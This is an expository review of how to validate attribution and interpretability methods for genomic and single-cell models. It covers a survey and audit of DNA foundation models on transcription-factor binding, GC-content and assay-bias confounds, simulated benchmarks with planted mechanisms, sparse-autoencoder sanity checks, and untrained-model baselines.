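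Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) measured how common these habits are in *Position*. They searched Web of Science for abstracts that combined a term such as "interpretability" or "SHAP" with terms from genomics and machine learning, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given ten worked examples and read the full texts. It recorded each paper's explanation methods, how the researchers checked the results, how many individual successes they presented and whether they reported a failure. It then went through each paper again to correct its own record. One author checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with the model on 96% to 100% of them, depending on the category.

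Most of the papers (86%) used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, with someone looking at the highlighted region and judging whether it made sense. Most of the others used indirect evidence, such as measured binding peaks or simplified synthetic data. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, checked the explanation with laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successes and typically did not disclose how many other cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed.

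These percentages are rough. The search also includes papers that mention interpretability only as future work, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe removing them, so the share with laboratory tests may be somewhat higher among papers that explain a model. The count of successes covers only individual examples, so a paper that gave average scores over thousands of sequences, as Chen and colleagues recommend, would count as having no successes.

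One of the ten worked examples describes a paper in which the top genes for two rare cell types had no known marker function, and the researchers presented them as potentially new findings. Gemini's instructions were to record this as "no failure reported", which accurately describes the paper. But if researchers treat a match with known biology as confirming the model and a mismatch as a discovery, no result can count against the model.

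### An audit with five transcription factors

The survey can't show how many of the papers' conclusions are wrong. To see what problems such practices might leave undetected, Zhou and colleagues ran an audit on transcription factor binding. Their positive examples were DNA sequences centred on binding peaks from ENCODE, a public collection of experiments. The negatives came from elsewhere in the genome and matched the positives in chromosome and length. They used about 289,000 sequences for training and about 11,500 from chromosome 9 for testing.

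They adapted three DNA foundation models to this task: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). They then explained the predictions with five methods: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in-silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. The categorical Jacobian measures how a change at one position affects the letters that the model predicts at the others.

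The answer key was UniBind, a database of binding sites. For a site $M$ of length $L$, Zhou and colleagues found the stretch $R$ of $L$ letters with the highest total attribution and calculated the overlap

$$\frac{|R \cap M|}{L},$$

which is 1 for a perfect hit and 0 for a complete miss.

They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so these two test whether an explanation picks up the site itself or only the DNA's general composition. GATA1's site is about six letters long, so it tests precision. The table gives their results for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models. The last column is their count of sequences with a UniBind site divided by the total number of sequences for that factor.

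| Factor | Chosen as | Accuracy | Overlap with the known site | Sequences with a known site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | easy case | 95% | median above 0.5 | 41% |
| GATA1 | short site | 94% | median mostly 0.2–0.4 | 35% |
| MAX | easy case | 89% | median 0.2–0.4 | 26% |
| SP1 | GC-rich surroundings | 87% | mostly near 0 | 11% |
| TBP | AT-rich surroundings | 85% | mostly near 0 | 5% |

All five methods usually found the CTCF site and nearly always missed the SP1 and TBP sites, even though NTv3 predicted binding correctly for at least 85% of sequences. The MAX site was not easy to find either, perhaps because its core, CACGTG, is also only six letters long. Single examples would have hidden these results. Zhou and colleagues show one sequence where the LIME scores peak exactly on the known site and another where they peak well away from it, and for most of the factors the second kind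 was far more common.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that background composition confounds the explanations. But as with any failure to match known biology, the cause may be the network, the explanation method or the reference answers.

### Whether the methods agree

If the methods rank positions differently for the same prediction, they can't all be good indicators of what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods' rankings of all positions in a sequence. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in-silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the lowest they mention was −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian.

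These numbers may overstate the disagreement. Most letters in a sequence hardly matter, so a rank correlation mainly compares how two methods order the unimportant ones. Suppose two methods put the same 20 letters of a 500-letter sequence at the top, in the same order, and rank the other 480 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation is only about 0.12, even though they agree perfectly on the letters that matter.

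The audit also compared the 20 top positions from each method, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either. The most similar pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, scored 0.494. Two lists of 20 that share $k$ positions have a similarity of $k/(40-k)$, so these methods shared about 13 of their 20 positions. Zhou and colleagues understate this overlap when they interpret the score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. Two random lists from a 500-letter sequence would share fewer than one position on average.

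Other pairs did worse, and some of the disagreement is probably real. Nagai and colleagues explain that a network can predict well on new sequences even if its output changes erratically between similar ones, which makes gradients unstable. Some of the methods also measure different things. The categorical Jacobian concerns the model's predictions of DNA letters, not of binding, so there is little reason to expect it to agree with integrated gradients.

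### What masking can show

A more direct check of faithfulness is to remove the letters that an explanation ranks highest. In the deletion test, Zhou and colleagues replaced letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, starting from the top of the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, the predicted probability of binding should fall quickly, leaving a small area under its curve. The insertion test starts with a sequence of only Ns and restores the letters in the same order, so a large area is better.

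For CTCF, in-silico mutagenesis gave the steepest fall in predicted binding, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. The curves separated within the first 20 to 50 deleted letters, which is roughly the scale of a motif. Across all the factors, integrated gradients did best most often. But for SP1 and TBP, the deletion area was close to 1 for every method, so NTv3 kept predicting binding whichever letters were deleted first. Zhou and colleagues infer that no method reliably found the features behind these predictions.

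The predictions may not have depended on any small set of letters. A network could, for example, use only the share of letters that are G or C. In a 500-letter sequence with 325 such letters (65%), masking 20 of them lowers the share to 61%, still far above the human genome's average of about 41%. An explanation that gave every G and C the same small score would describe this network correctly, but masking its 20 top-scoring letters would have little effect on the prediction, and the explanation would overlap poorly with the known site.

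Composition can't fully explain the result if the masking continued to the end of the sequence, because no G or C would be left by then. An area near 1 would mean that the network predicts binding even for a sequence made almost entirely of N. This is possible because such sequences are very rare in real training data, so training doesn't determine what the network should output for them. For the same reason, a fall in the prediction could mean either that the masking removed a binding site or that the input was unlike anything in the training data.

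Masking is even harder to interpret for DNABERT-2, which splits DNA into chunks from a vocabulary of 4,096 (*DNA Language Models*, 2026). A single N can therefore also change how the letters around it are grouped. The chunks limit precision too, because a six-letter GATA1 site may fall inside just one or two of them.

One remedy is to use ordinary letters. Nagai and colleagues recommend making a change in many randomised backgrounds and averaging the results, so that an accidental pattern in one background doesn't decide the outcome. Random DNA isn't natural either, but it contains letters the network was trained on. Another remedy is to add a baseline that masks the same number of letters in random order, because any effect of N itself should then appear in both curves. Zhou and colleagues recommend this baseline, but their own audit compares the five methods only with each other.

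### Where the answer key comes from

Zhou and colleagues call the UniBind sites experimentally validated. In fact they are predictions that combine an experiment with a motif that was already known. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021), in *UniBind*, started from binding peaks, which are usually a few hundred letters wide, and from the factor's motif in JASPAR. The motif gives the probability $p_i(b)$ of finding letter $b$ at position $i$. A candidate site $s$ typically gets the score

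$$S(s) = \sum_i \log\frac{p_i(s_i)}{q(s_i)},$$

where $q(b)$ is how common the letter is in background DNA.

They adjusted each motif so that its scores separated the peaks from random sequences with the same GC content. They then set a minimum score and a maximum distance from the centre of the peak, and kept each peak's best site within these limits. Some peaks had no such site. For the stricter of their two collections, they also dropped every dataset whose adjusted motif no longer resembled the one in JASPAR.

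The sites are still better evidence than motif matches alone. For example, evolution has conserved them more strongly, which suggests that many have a function, though Riudavets Puig and colleagues don't expect all of them to have one. But the answer key is itself built from motif matches, so a high overlap means that the attribution lands on the best match to the JASPAR motif near the centre of the peak. If the network relies on a second copy of the site or on a partner protein's motif, the overlap is zero, even if that other site helps the factor to bind.

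This matters little for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, but a great deal for TBP. Only 5% of the TBP sequences have a UniBind site, so if about half of the sequences are negatives, roughly nine in ten TBP peaks have none. Riudavets Puig and colleagues note that a peak can appear where a factor attaches to another protein instead of binding the DNA itself. A network that relied only on TBP's own motif would miss most of the TBP peaks, so it has to use something else to reach 85% accuracy. A correct explanation of an accurate network might well have low overlap with the UniBind sites.

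Some independent evidence supports this reading. *Learning In-Silico Maps of Transcription Factor Binding and Cooperativity interactions* found that leading DNA models often predict a transcription factor's binding from a broad set of motifs that occur together, rather than from the factor's own motif.

The successes also need a baseline. The audit's sequences are centred on the peaks, and UniBind picks sites near the centre. A method that always chose the middle of the sequence would therefore overlap with some known sites, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many.

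### Composition as a correlate

Zhou and colleagues don't mention matching the negatives for GC content. If SP1 peaks are rich in G and C and the negatives are not, a network can tell them apart without recognising any binding sites. GC content is then a correlate that also works on held-out chromosomes, because they contain the same difference.

*Genome-wide prediction of topoisomerase IIβ binding by architectural factors and chromatin accessibility* gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The study predicts where TOP2B, an enzyme that relieves tangles in DNA, binds to the genome. It measures performance with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random true site above a random false one (0.5 is chance). Models that used only the DNA sequence had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84 when the negatives were random stretches of the genome, but 0.58 to 0.66 when the negatives were GC-matched,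 a loss of more than half their advantage over chance.

Pretrained DNA models may respond strongly to base composition even before training on binding. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) kept the motifs in a bacterial control sequence fixed and raised the share of A and T around them from 30% to 80%. The probability that the models assigned to the sequence rose steadily with that share, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96.

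The obvious fix is to match the negatives to the positives, which can be done in several ways. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines the same five factors with negatives that match the positives' distribution of GC content in steps of two percentage points. It notes that the standard advice to match GC content doesn't specify a matching rule, and that changing the negatives changes how often explanations recover the known site. Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020), in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, compared genomic negatives with shuffled copies of the positive sequences. Shuffling preserves composition exactly, but a network might then learn to tell natural DNA from shuffled DNA.

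Repeating the audit with matched negatives would help explain the failure on SP1. If the overlap rose, the original networks had probably relied on composition, and the explanations were accurate in leaving out the site. If it stayed near zero, the methods and the answer key would be the most likely causes.

### When the correlate is the assay

Composition is a property of the DNA, but a correlate can also come from the assay, the laboratory measurement that the network learns to predict. Several assays use an enzyme to cut DNA and then count the cuts at each position, but enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others. A network that learns this preference will predict the counts better, even on held-out chromosomes, because the same enzyme cut those too.

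*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISA, a method that makes this visible. It comes from Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory, which also helped to develop BPNet. Ordinary attribution gives each letter a single score, but PISA calculates a separate score $P_{i \to j}$ for the effect of the letter at position $i$ on the predicted signal at position $j$. On a grid with $i along the horizontal axis and $j$ along the vertical, a motif that affects a wide region appears as a vertical stripe. An enzyme's preference affects only the cuts close to a letter, so it appears as a band along the diagonal.

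They first looked at a network trained on ATAC-seq, an assay of how open the DNA is, in fruit fly embryos. In one well-studied regulatory region, the diagonal band overshadowed the stripes from three binding sites for Zelda, a factor that opens up DNA. To remove the band, they used an existing correction that trains one network on closed DNA, where the cuts reflect little except the enzyme's preference. They froze that network and trained a second one to supply the rest of the signal:

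$$\ln P_{\text{experiment}} = \ln P_{\text{bias}} + \ln P_{\text{biology}} .$$

The second network's grid showed only the Zelda stripes.

MNase-seq needed a new idea. This assay maps nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around, with an enzyme that digests the exposed DNA and leaves protected fragments of about 150 letters. The enzyme has a strong preference for A and T, and it's hard to separate this from the sequences that really do position nucleosomes. McAnany and colleagues had the network predict the left and right ends of the fragments separately. They reasoned that a letter that helps to position a nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while the enzyme's preference should affect only the nearer end. For a letter $i$ near the left end, subtraction therefore isolates the bias:

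$$P^{\text{left}}_{i \to \text{left end}} - P^{\text{right}}_{i \to \text{right end}} = P^{\text{bias}}_{i \to \text{left end}} .$$

For example, if a letter contributes 0.9 to the left end and 0.2 to the right end, 0.7 comes from the enzyme and 0.2 from the nucleosome. The assumption of equal effects isn't strictly true for partly unwrapped nucleosomes, but restricting the data to fragments of uniform size didn't change how well the bias model worked.

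Before the correction, the network had learned real yeast motifs along with many patterns that came from the enzyme, and the two were hard to tell apart. A report of only the matches to known motifs would have been accurate, but readers would not have known how much of the prediction depended on the enzyme. After the correction, the remaining patterns were recognisable, such as the motifs of Abf1 and Reb1, which biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes.

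The group also used the corrected network to design small mutations that should move a nucleosome in living yeast, so their inference doesn't rest only on a match. The nucleosome moved as predicted in two of the three strains they tested, but the prediction was wrong in the third.

PISA can expose a bias that acts locally, but it would be less useful for exposing the influence of GC content, which need not lie along the diagonal. Some real effects are also fairly local. McAnany and colleagues found that a repeat of the letters C and A creates a small dip in the openness of fly DNA, with slightly raised shoulders, all within about 100 letters. They also found a similar pattern in the cutting enzyme's preference. Ordinary attribution gave this repeat almost no score in the region they examined because the dip and the shoulders nearly cancel out, although the network clearly uses the repeat.

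### Guidelines and objections

Zhou and colleagues propose guidelines, ordered by how much effort they take. At a minimum, researchers should apply at least three methods of different types and report how well they agree. They should compare the scores with random scores and with scores for shuffled sequences, choose a measure of success before looking at the explanations, and report its distribution over all test samples. If they show an example, they should say how they chose it.

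Researchers with more computing time should test whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Masking the highest-scoring DNA letters should lower the prediction more than masking random ones, and keeping only the highest-scoring letters should preserve it. Researchers should also check whether the explanations get worse for uncertain predictions, for GC-rich or AT-rich DNA, or for different kinds of regulatory region. The most demanding guideline covers laboratory experiments.

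Most of this takes little work, and reporting whole distributions would be enough to fix the problem of three examples picked from a hundred. The advice on agreement is weaker. Under the recommended workflow, researchers should stop if the methods strongly disagree, but in the audit the rank correlations were low for every factor. Following the rule literally would have ended the analysis even for CTCF, where all the methods usually found the site. The guidelines also don't explicitly recommend GC-matched negatives in training or a comparison with an untrained network.

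Zhou and colleagues also argue that other grounds for trusting a method are not enough. A method can satisfy mathematical axioms such as completeness and still highlight a spurious correlation. Experts tend to notice what they expect, and a peak close to a binding site can look like a hit when it is a miss. General benchmarks for explanation methods lack features of DNA such as short motifs buried in long sequences, so they don't show whether a method works on such sequences.

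Zhou and colleagues also answer the objection that an accurate model must have learned real biology. They point out that GC content and similar shortcuts can make a model accurate too, but calling accuracy and the quality of explanations "orthogonal" is too strong for their own results. For NTv3, the overlap with known sites was highest for CTCF, where the network was most accurate, and lowest for SP1 and TBP, where it was least accurate. Five factors are too few to establish a trend, but low accuracy is at least a reason to expect poor recovery. DNABERT-2, for example, classified only 59% of the MAX sequences correctly, so it may not have learned the MAX site.

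Zhou and colleagues say that laboratory tests often give the strongest evidence, but a laboratory can run only a handful per study. If researchers test only the highest-scoring predictions, they won't find out how often the others are wrong.

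## Simulated data with a planted mechanism

UniBind was an incomplete answer key for the audit, and no better one exists for real cells. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the data. They specify a mechanism, generate data from it, train a network on those data and compare the explanation with the mechanism. Because they know the whole mechanism, a mismatch points to a problem with the network or the explanation, not to a gap in a database.

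A simulation can also exclude other features that correlate with binding. If a researcher plants a single motif in random DNA, neither GC content nor a partner protein's motif can help predict binding, so a network that does well on new sequences must be using the planted motif.

### Explanation Verification

*Best Practices for Interpretable Machine Learning in Computational Biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a routine check called Explanation Verification. Researchers plant the kind of pattern they hope to discover in simulated data, train the same type of network as in the real study, apply the same explanation method, and measure how often it finds the pattern. They are meant to do this before expensive laboratory work, and the check is most useful when too little is known to compare the explanation with established biology.

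One study tested three published workflows on simulated data, starting with BPNet and DeepLIFT. The data were random sequences with five known motifs inserted under different binding rules. When binding was simple or two factors competed, DeepLIFT scored the planted motifs significantly above the background about 54% of the time. When two factors had to cooperate, it did so only 1.5% of the time, averaged over 20 pairs of motifs.

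Attributions can give credit to motifs that have an effect only together. If the output is $x_1x_2$, which is 1 only when both motifs are present, integrated gradients gives each motif 0.5, and deleting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The failure could therefore come from DeepLIFT or from a network that never learned the pairing. Checking the network's accuracy on new synthetic sequences helps to distinguish these possibilities, which is why Chen and colleagues test the model before the explanation.

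Researchers added an artificial circular feature to microscope images of cells, then applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction. The highlighted area and the true feature had an average intersection-over-union of 0.192. For two regions of equal size, that means the overlap covers about a third of each. Grad-CAM usually highlighted the right part of the image but distorted the feature's shape.

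The last workflow bears on the proposal to build known biology into a network's architecture. In a knowledge-primed neural network, hidden units stand for real regulatory molecules, and researchers read the trained weights as the explanation. Chen and colleagues planted a pathway in which two genes act together on one regulator, which then changes the state of the cell. The trained network gave some weight to this pathway, but also to every other regulator that the two genes could act through. Only 18% of the weights had the right sign (activating or repressing), although guessing would get about half of them right. Signs are a poor guide in many networks, however. With tanh units, for example, reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. When Chen and colleagues retrained the network with new random seeds, the most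 important connections stayed the same, so stability across seeds does not show that an explanation is correct.

Other fields have adopted the check. *Enhancing property and activity prediction and interpretation using multiple molecular graph representations*, a paper on networks that predict the properties of small molecules, includes five synthetic datasets with planted binding rules.

### A simulated network of 128 genes

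Biologists often want to recover a whole network of links between genes from a model, rather than one pattern. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), mostly from Microsoft Research, planted such a network in simulated cells with 128 genes and also examined marker genes in real cells. In the simulation, each gene had ten randomly chosen regulators, giving 1,280 of 16,256 possible links. Each link had a random sign and a strength between 1 and 3. For a second cellular context, they rewired half of each gene's incoming links and changed the baseline activity.

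The activity of the genes, $\mathbf{x}$, follows a linear stochastic equation:

$$d\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\gamma})\,dt + \sigma\,d\mathbf{w} .$$

The entry $A_{ji}$ is the direct influence of gene $i$ on gene $j$, $\mathbf{b}$ sets the baseline, and the last term adds random noise. The vector $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is the perturbation, a constant push on one gene and zero for the others. Equations that describe change over time suit gene networks because genes often regulate each other in loops. *Causal Modeling with Stationary Diffusions* (2023) points out that structural causal models, a more common tool, generally can't represent such loops. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then converted the activities into noisy counts, estimating the noise level from a real experiment.

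They trained a model in two stages. First, they trained scGPT, a single-cell foundation model, to fill in hidden gene activities in eight million unperturbed cells. They then attached STATE, a network that predicts what perturbed cells will look like from a set of unperturbed cells and a label for the perturbed gene. They trained the combined model on another five million unperturbed cells and one million perturbed cells.

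The model's predictions were moderately good. On average, the predicted profile was closer to the correct perturbation's profile than to those of 96% of the others. But its error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that makes the same prediction for every perturbation. The model beat this baseline only on the 20 genes that responded most.

### Direct and total effects

There are two reasonable answer keys for this simulation. The direct effects of a perturbation are

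$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\gamma},$$

which is nonzero for the genes that the perturbed gene regulates itself. The total effects also include everything that happens further downstream. Once the system has settled, the average activity satisfies $\mathbf{A}\bar{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\gamma} = 0$, so the perturbation changes it by

$$\mathbf{t} = -\mathbf{A}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\gamma}.$$

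Take a chain in which gene 1 activates gene 2 and gene 2 activates gene 3. Each link has strength 1, and each gene's activity decays at a rate of 1:

$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Pushing gene 1 with $\boldsymbol{\gamma} = (1, 0, 0)$ gives $\mathbf{d} = (-1, 1, 0)$. The −1 is gene 1's own decay, which the study does not score, so gene 2 is the only direct target. The total effects are $\mathbf{t} = (1, 1, 1)$, so gene 3 rises as much as gene 2, although gene 1 has no direct link to gene 3.

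Conversely, a direct target can show no response. If gene 1 also represses gene 3 directly with strength −1, the two routes cancel out and $\mathbf{t} = (1, 1, 0)$. An explanation that ranks genes by their response would count gene 3 as a target in the first network and miss it in the second.

One perturbation is therefore not enough to tell direct targets from indirect ones, but several together can be. For the original chain, pushing each gene in turn gives these total effects:

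| Perturbed gene | Change in gene 1 | Change in gene 2 | Change in gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pushing gene 2 alone shows that gene 3 rises by 1 whenever gene 2 rises by 1. This effect fully explains why gene 3 rises when gene 1 is pushed, so no direct link from gene 1 to gene 3 is needed. In general, if the columns of $\mathbf{T}$ are the total effects and $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ is the diagonal matrix of the pushes, then $\mathbf{A} = -\boldsymbol{\Gamma}\mathbf{T}^{-1}$.

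Salehkaleybar (2026), in *One Intervention per Component is Enough*, proved a related result for interventions that cut a gene's incoming links. One intervention in each group of genes connected in loops is enough to determine every link up to a common scale, under conditions, some of which were checked only numerically. Changes in average activity alone generally mark everything downstream of the group, so the method also uses how the genes vary together to separate the direct links.

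The simulated experiment perturbed all 128 genes, so its data contained a lot of information about the network. But the model could have predicted well without learning the network. Its test cells came from the same perturbations and contexts as its training cells, so memorising 128 average responses in each context would have been enough. Those memorised responses would be wrong in a new context with different links. Qi and Chapfuwa, whose simulator the Microsoft group followed, tested models on this harder problem in *Mechanisms Matter* (2026). None of their models generalised between contexts with different causal mechanisms, even on synthetic data.

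### What the attributions recovered

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the model in two ways. Perturbation relevance traces each gene's predicted activity back to the label for the perturbed gene. Gene relevance traces the prediction back to the perturbed gene's activity in the unperturbed cell. They scored each on whether it ranked direct targets highly, gave the right signs, and ordered genes by total effect.

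Perturbation relevance appears fairly faithful to the model. Removing the perturbation label reduced the correlation between predicted and true responses from 0.506 to 0.035, and the sizes of the relevance scores correlated well with the resulting changes in output (rank correlation 0.814). But relevance recovered the network only about as well as the model's predicted changes in activity did, with a slight advantage on total effects. Comparing the simulated perturbed cells with unperturbed ones, which does not require the model, recovered the network much better than anything derived from it.

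Gene relevance did find direct links more often than chance. As a null model, the group rewired the true network 999 times, keeping the number of links into and out of each gene. None of the rewired networks matched the scores as well as the true one did, which gives

$$p = \frac{1 + 0}{1000} = 0.001,$$

the smallest value that 999 rewirings allow. But the recovery was modest, and gene relevance did not recover the signs or the total effects. This is partly because it measures what a gene's normal activity contributes, not what happens when someone pushes the gene. Masking the gene in the input, which tests the same dependence more directly, gave results close to those for the rewired networks. The p-value is good evidence that the scores contain some information about the links, but weak evidence that the model has learned the network.

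The group developed its analysis on one context and looked at the other only after finalizing the method. The results were similar in both, so repeated tuning is unlikely to explain them.

The attributions were more useful for auditing the model. Its predictions were better for perturbations where more of the relevance went to the perturbation label. The rank correlation was 0.897, or 0.666 after adjusting for simple properties of the output. A researcher could run this check on real data without knowing any of the links.

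### When only some of the links are known

Nobody knows the full regulatory network of a real cell, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues imitated an analyst with partial knowledge. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that responded most and revealed only which of these were direct targets. They then measured recall, the share of these known targets that appeared among an explanation's top 20 genes.

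They first compared the results with two common null models, one that replaces the known targets with random ones and one that shuffles the targets between perturbations. All the explanations clearly beat both. They then used rewired networks that keep each gene's number of links, as in the earlier test, and none of the explanations did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. They concluded that the explanations favoured genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish the direct targets among them.

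An invented example shows how this can happen. Two of the six most responsive genes are direct targets. An explanation that merely copies the response has all six in its top 20, so it finds both targets and its recall is 100%. The table gives the expected recall if other genes, chosen from 127, replace the true targets.

| Genes counted as targets | Expected recall |
|---|---|
| The two true targets | 100% |
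| Two random genes | 16% |
| Two targets of an unrelated perturbation | about 16% |
| Two of the same six genes, chosen by rewiring the network | 100% |

The explanation looks excellent against the random and shuffled targets because those are mostly genes that hardly respond to this perturbation. Rewiring changes which of the responsive genes count as targets but not how strongly they respond, so only an explanation that separates direct from indirect targets could beat the rewired control.

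Keeping each gene's number of links matters for another reason in real networks, where some genes have far more links than others. If half of all regulators act on one gene, an explanation that ranks this gene first for every regulator will be right half the time. Compared with random targets, this would look like knowledge of the network. In a rewired network the gene has just as many regulators, so the explanation does equally well there and gets no credit. In the Microsoft simulation, every gene has exactly ten regulators, so differences in the number of regulators can't account for the result.

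Despite this failure, the explanations may still contain some information about direct links. Six genes for each of 128 perturbations make only 768 pairs, and only some of these are true links, so the test could miss a weak signal like the one that gene relevance showed with the full network. But the sparse case is closer to ordinary practice. The known targets of a real gene probably include many that researchers noticed because they respond strongly. An explanation that copies the response would match them whether or not the model had learned the links, so the likelihood ratio of such a match is near 1.

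### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Simulation is also useful for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because nobody knows the true features of a real network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active in each sample. The team gave four leading SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct average number active per sample.

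They measured how much of the variance in the activity each SAE explained, and compared its directions with the true ones. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%.

The recovered features were almost all common. With the frequencies used in the simulation, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all activations, so an SAE can reproduce much of the activity while missing nearly all the rare ones. If the same holds for protein models, an SAE might find a widespread motif and miss a rare one that the model also represents.

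Rarity is only part of the explanation. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it strictly limits the number of active features in every sample, which leaves less room for alternative ways to reproduce the activity.

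They argue that realistic data would be harder still, because their simulated features occur independently of each other. But their test is unusually hard in one respect, because the artificial features interfere with each other more than features in a language model would. Random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, but only by about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of a language model they also studied.

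In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including features that tend to occur together and features that appear only when a more general one does. They also found that better reconstruction does not always mean better features. The Matryoshka design had the best features in their comparison, despite poor reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka had the worst feature recovery and TopK the best. The two groups used different recovery scores, and the first comparison did not include TopK, but the disagreement suggests that a ranking from synthetic data can depend heavily on the details of the test.

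### From a simulation to a cell

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is less informative. TopK did best on the artificial features, but on a real language model it performed about as well with some of its parts fixed at random values as it did when fully trained. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that its earlier advantage was an artefact of the simplified test.

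The simulated gene network is also simpler than a cell in ways that probably favour the explanations. Its equations are linear, so doubling a perturbation doubles its effect, and perturbing two genes together gives the sum of their separate effects. Relevance propagation suits such a system because its scores are also additive. In cells, responses level off and some genes act only in combination. DeepLIFT nearly always missed the planted motifs when the mechanism involved cooperation. The simulated data also include every gene in the network, whereas an RNA experiment leaves out many of the proteins that regulate genes.

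Leaving correlates out of simulated data also limits what the results can show. A network trained on planted motifs in random DNA can't rely on GC content, so its success doesn't show what the same kind of network would do with real binding peaks, where GC content does help. To test this, researchers could plant a correlate alongside the true cause and check which of the two the model uses.

*Inferring gene regulatory network from single-cell transcriptomes with graph autoencoder model* acknowledges that synthetic networks may not reflect the complexity of real regulation, but defends them as the only realistic answer key with complete information. *Network methods for diagonal integration of unpaired single-cell multiomics data* describes a comparison in which every gene network inference method tested did poorly on experimental data, while those designed for single cells did marginally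 better on one simulated dataset. Incomplete experimental answer keys may explain some of the poor performance.

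## Comparisons with models that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test a match on real data, without planting anything. They keep the data and the explanation method, swap the trained model for one that can't have learned the biology, and see whether the match still appears. The substitute might have random weights, for example, or training labels that someone has shuffled. Its matches give an estimate of the denominator in

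$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the model learned something})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{the model learned nothing})} .$$

If explanations of trained and untrained models match known biology equally often, the ratio of their match rates is 1 and a match is no evidence of learning. The trained model may still have learned a great deal.

### From gene signatures to saliency maps

Cancer researchers had this problem with gene signatures, sets of genes whose activity reflects some mechanism. They would find a signature in cells or mice, show that it predicted how long patients survived, and conclude that the mechanism mattered in human cancer. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested signatures that had nothing to do with cancer. In data on 295 breast cancer patients, a signature of how laughter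 after a meal affects blood cells predicted survival, and so did one of social defeat in mice.

They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random gene sets, drawing 1,000 sets of the same size for each signature. Only 18 of the 47 beat 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median one. The random sets did well mainly because of cell division. Patients whose tumour cells divide a lot tend to do worse, and 58% of measured genes rose or fell with an index of cell division. Adjusting for this index removed most of the link between the signatures and survival. Deleting the known cell-cycle genes from a signature was not enough to do this, because so many other genes also vary with cell division.

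Large random sets did especially well, and averaging explains why. Suppose each gene has a correlation of $r$ with cell division and the genes are otherwise independent. After flipping the sign of genes that fall as cell division rises, the average of $n$ genes has a correlation of

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/n}}$$

with cell division. If $r$ is 0.3, this is 0.71 for 10 genes and 0.95 for 100. A large random set is therefore a good measure of cell division, and more than 90% of the random sets with over 100 genes predicted survival significantly.

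*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* disputes part of this. It reports that published cancer signatures do beat random signatures when judged by an empirical p-value, which usually means the share of random signatures that do at least as well. Both papers evaluate the published signatures by comparing them with random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied similar reasoning to attributions for image networks. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised them. An attribution that depends on what the network learned should change in both tests, and the plain gradient did. Guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative signals as they pass back through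 the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

With random weights, the signs of the integrated gradients scores no longer agreed with the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. This is probably because every score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so the scores partly reflect the input whatever the network computes. In gene activity data, very active genes will therefore tend to get large scores even from an untrained network. DNA should be less affected, because every position holds exactly one letter and the factor is normally the same size everywhere.

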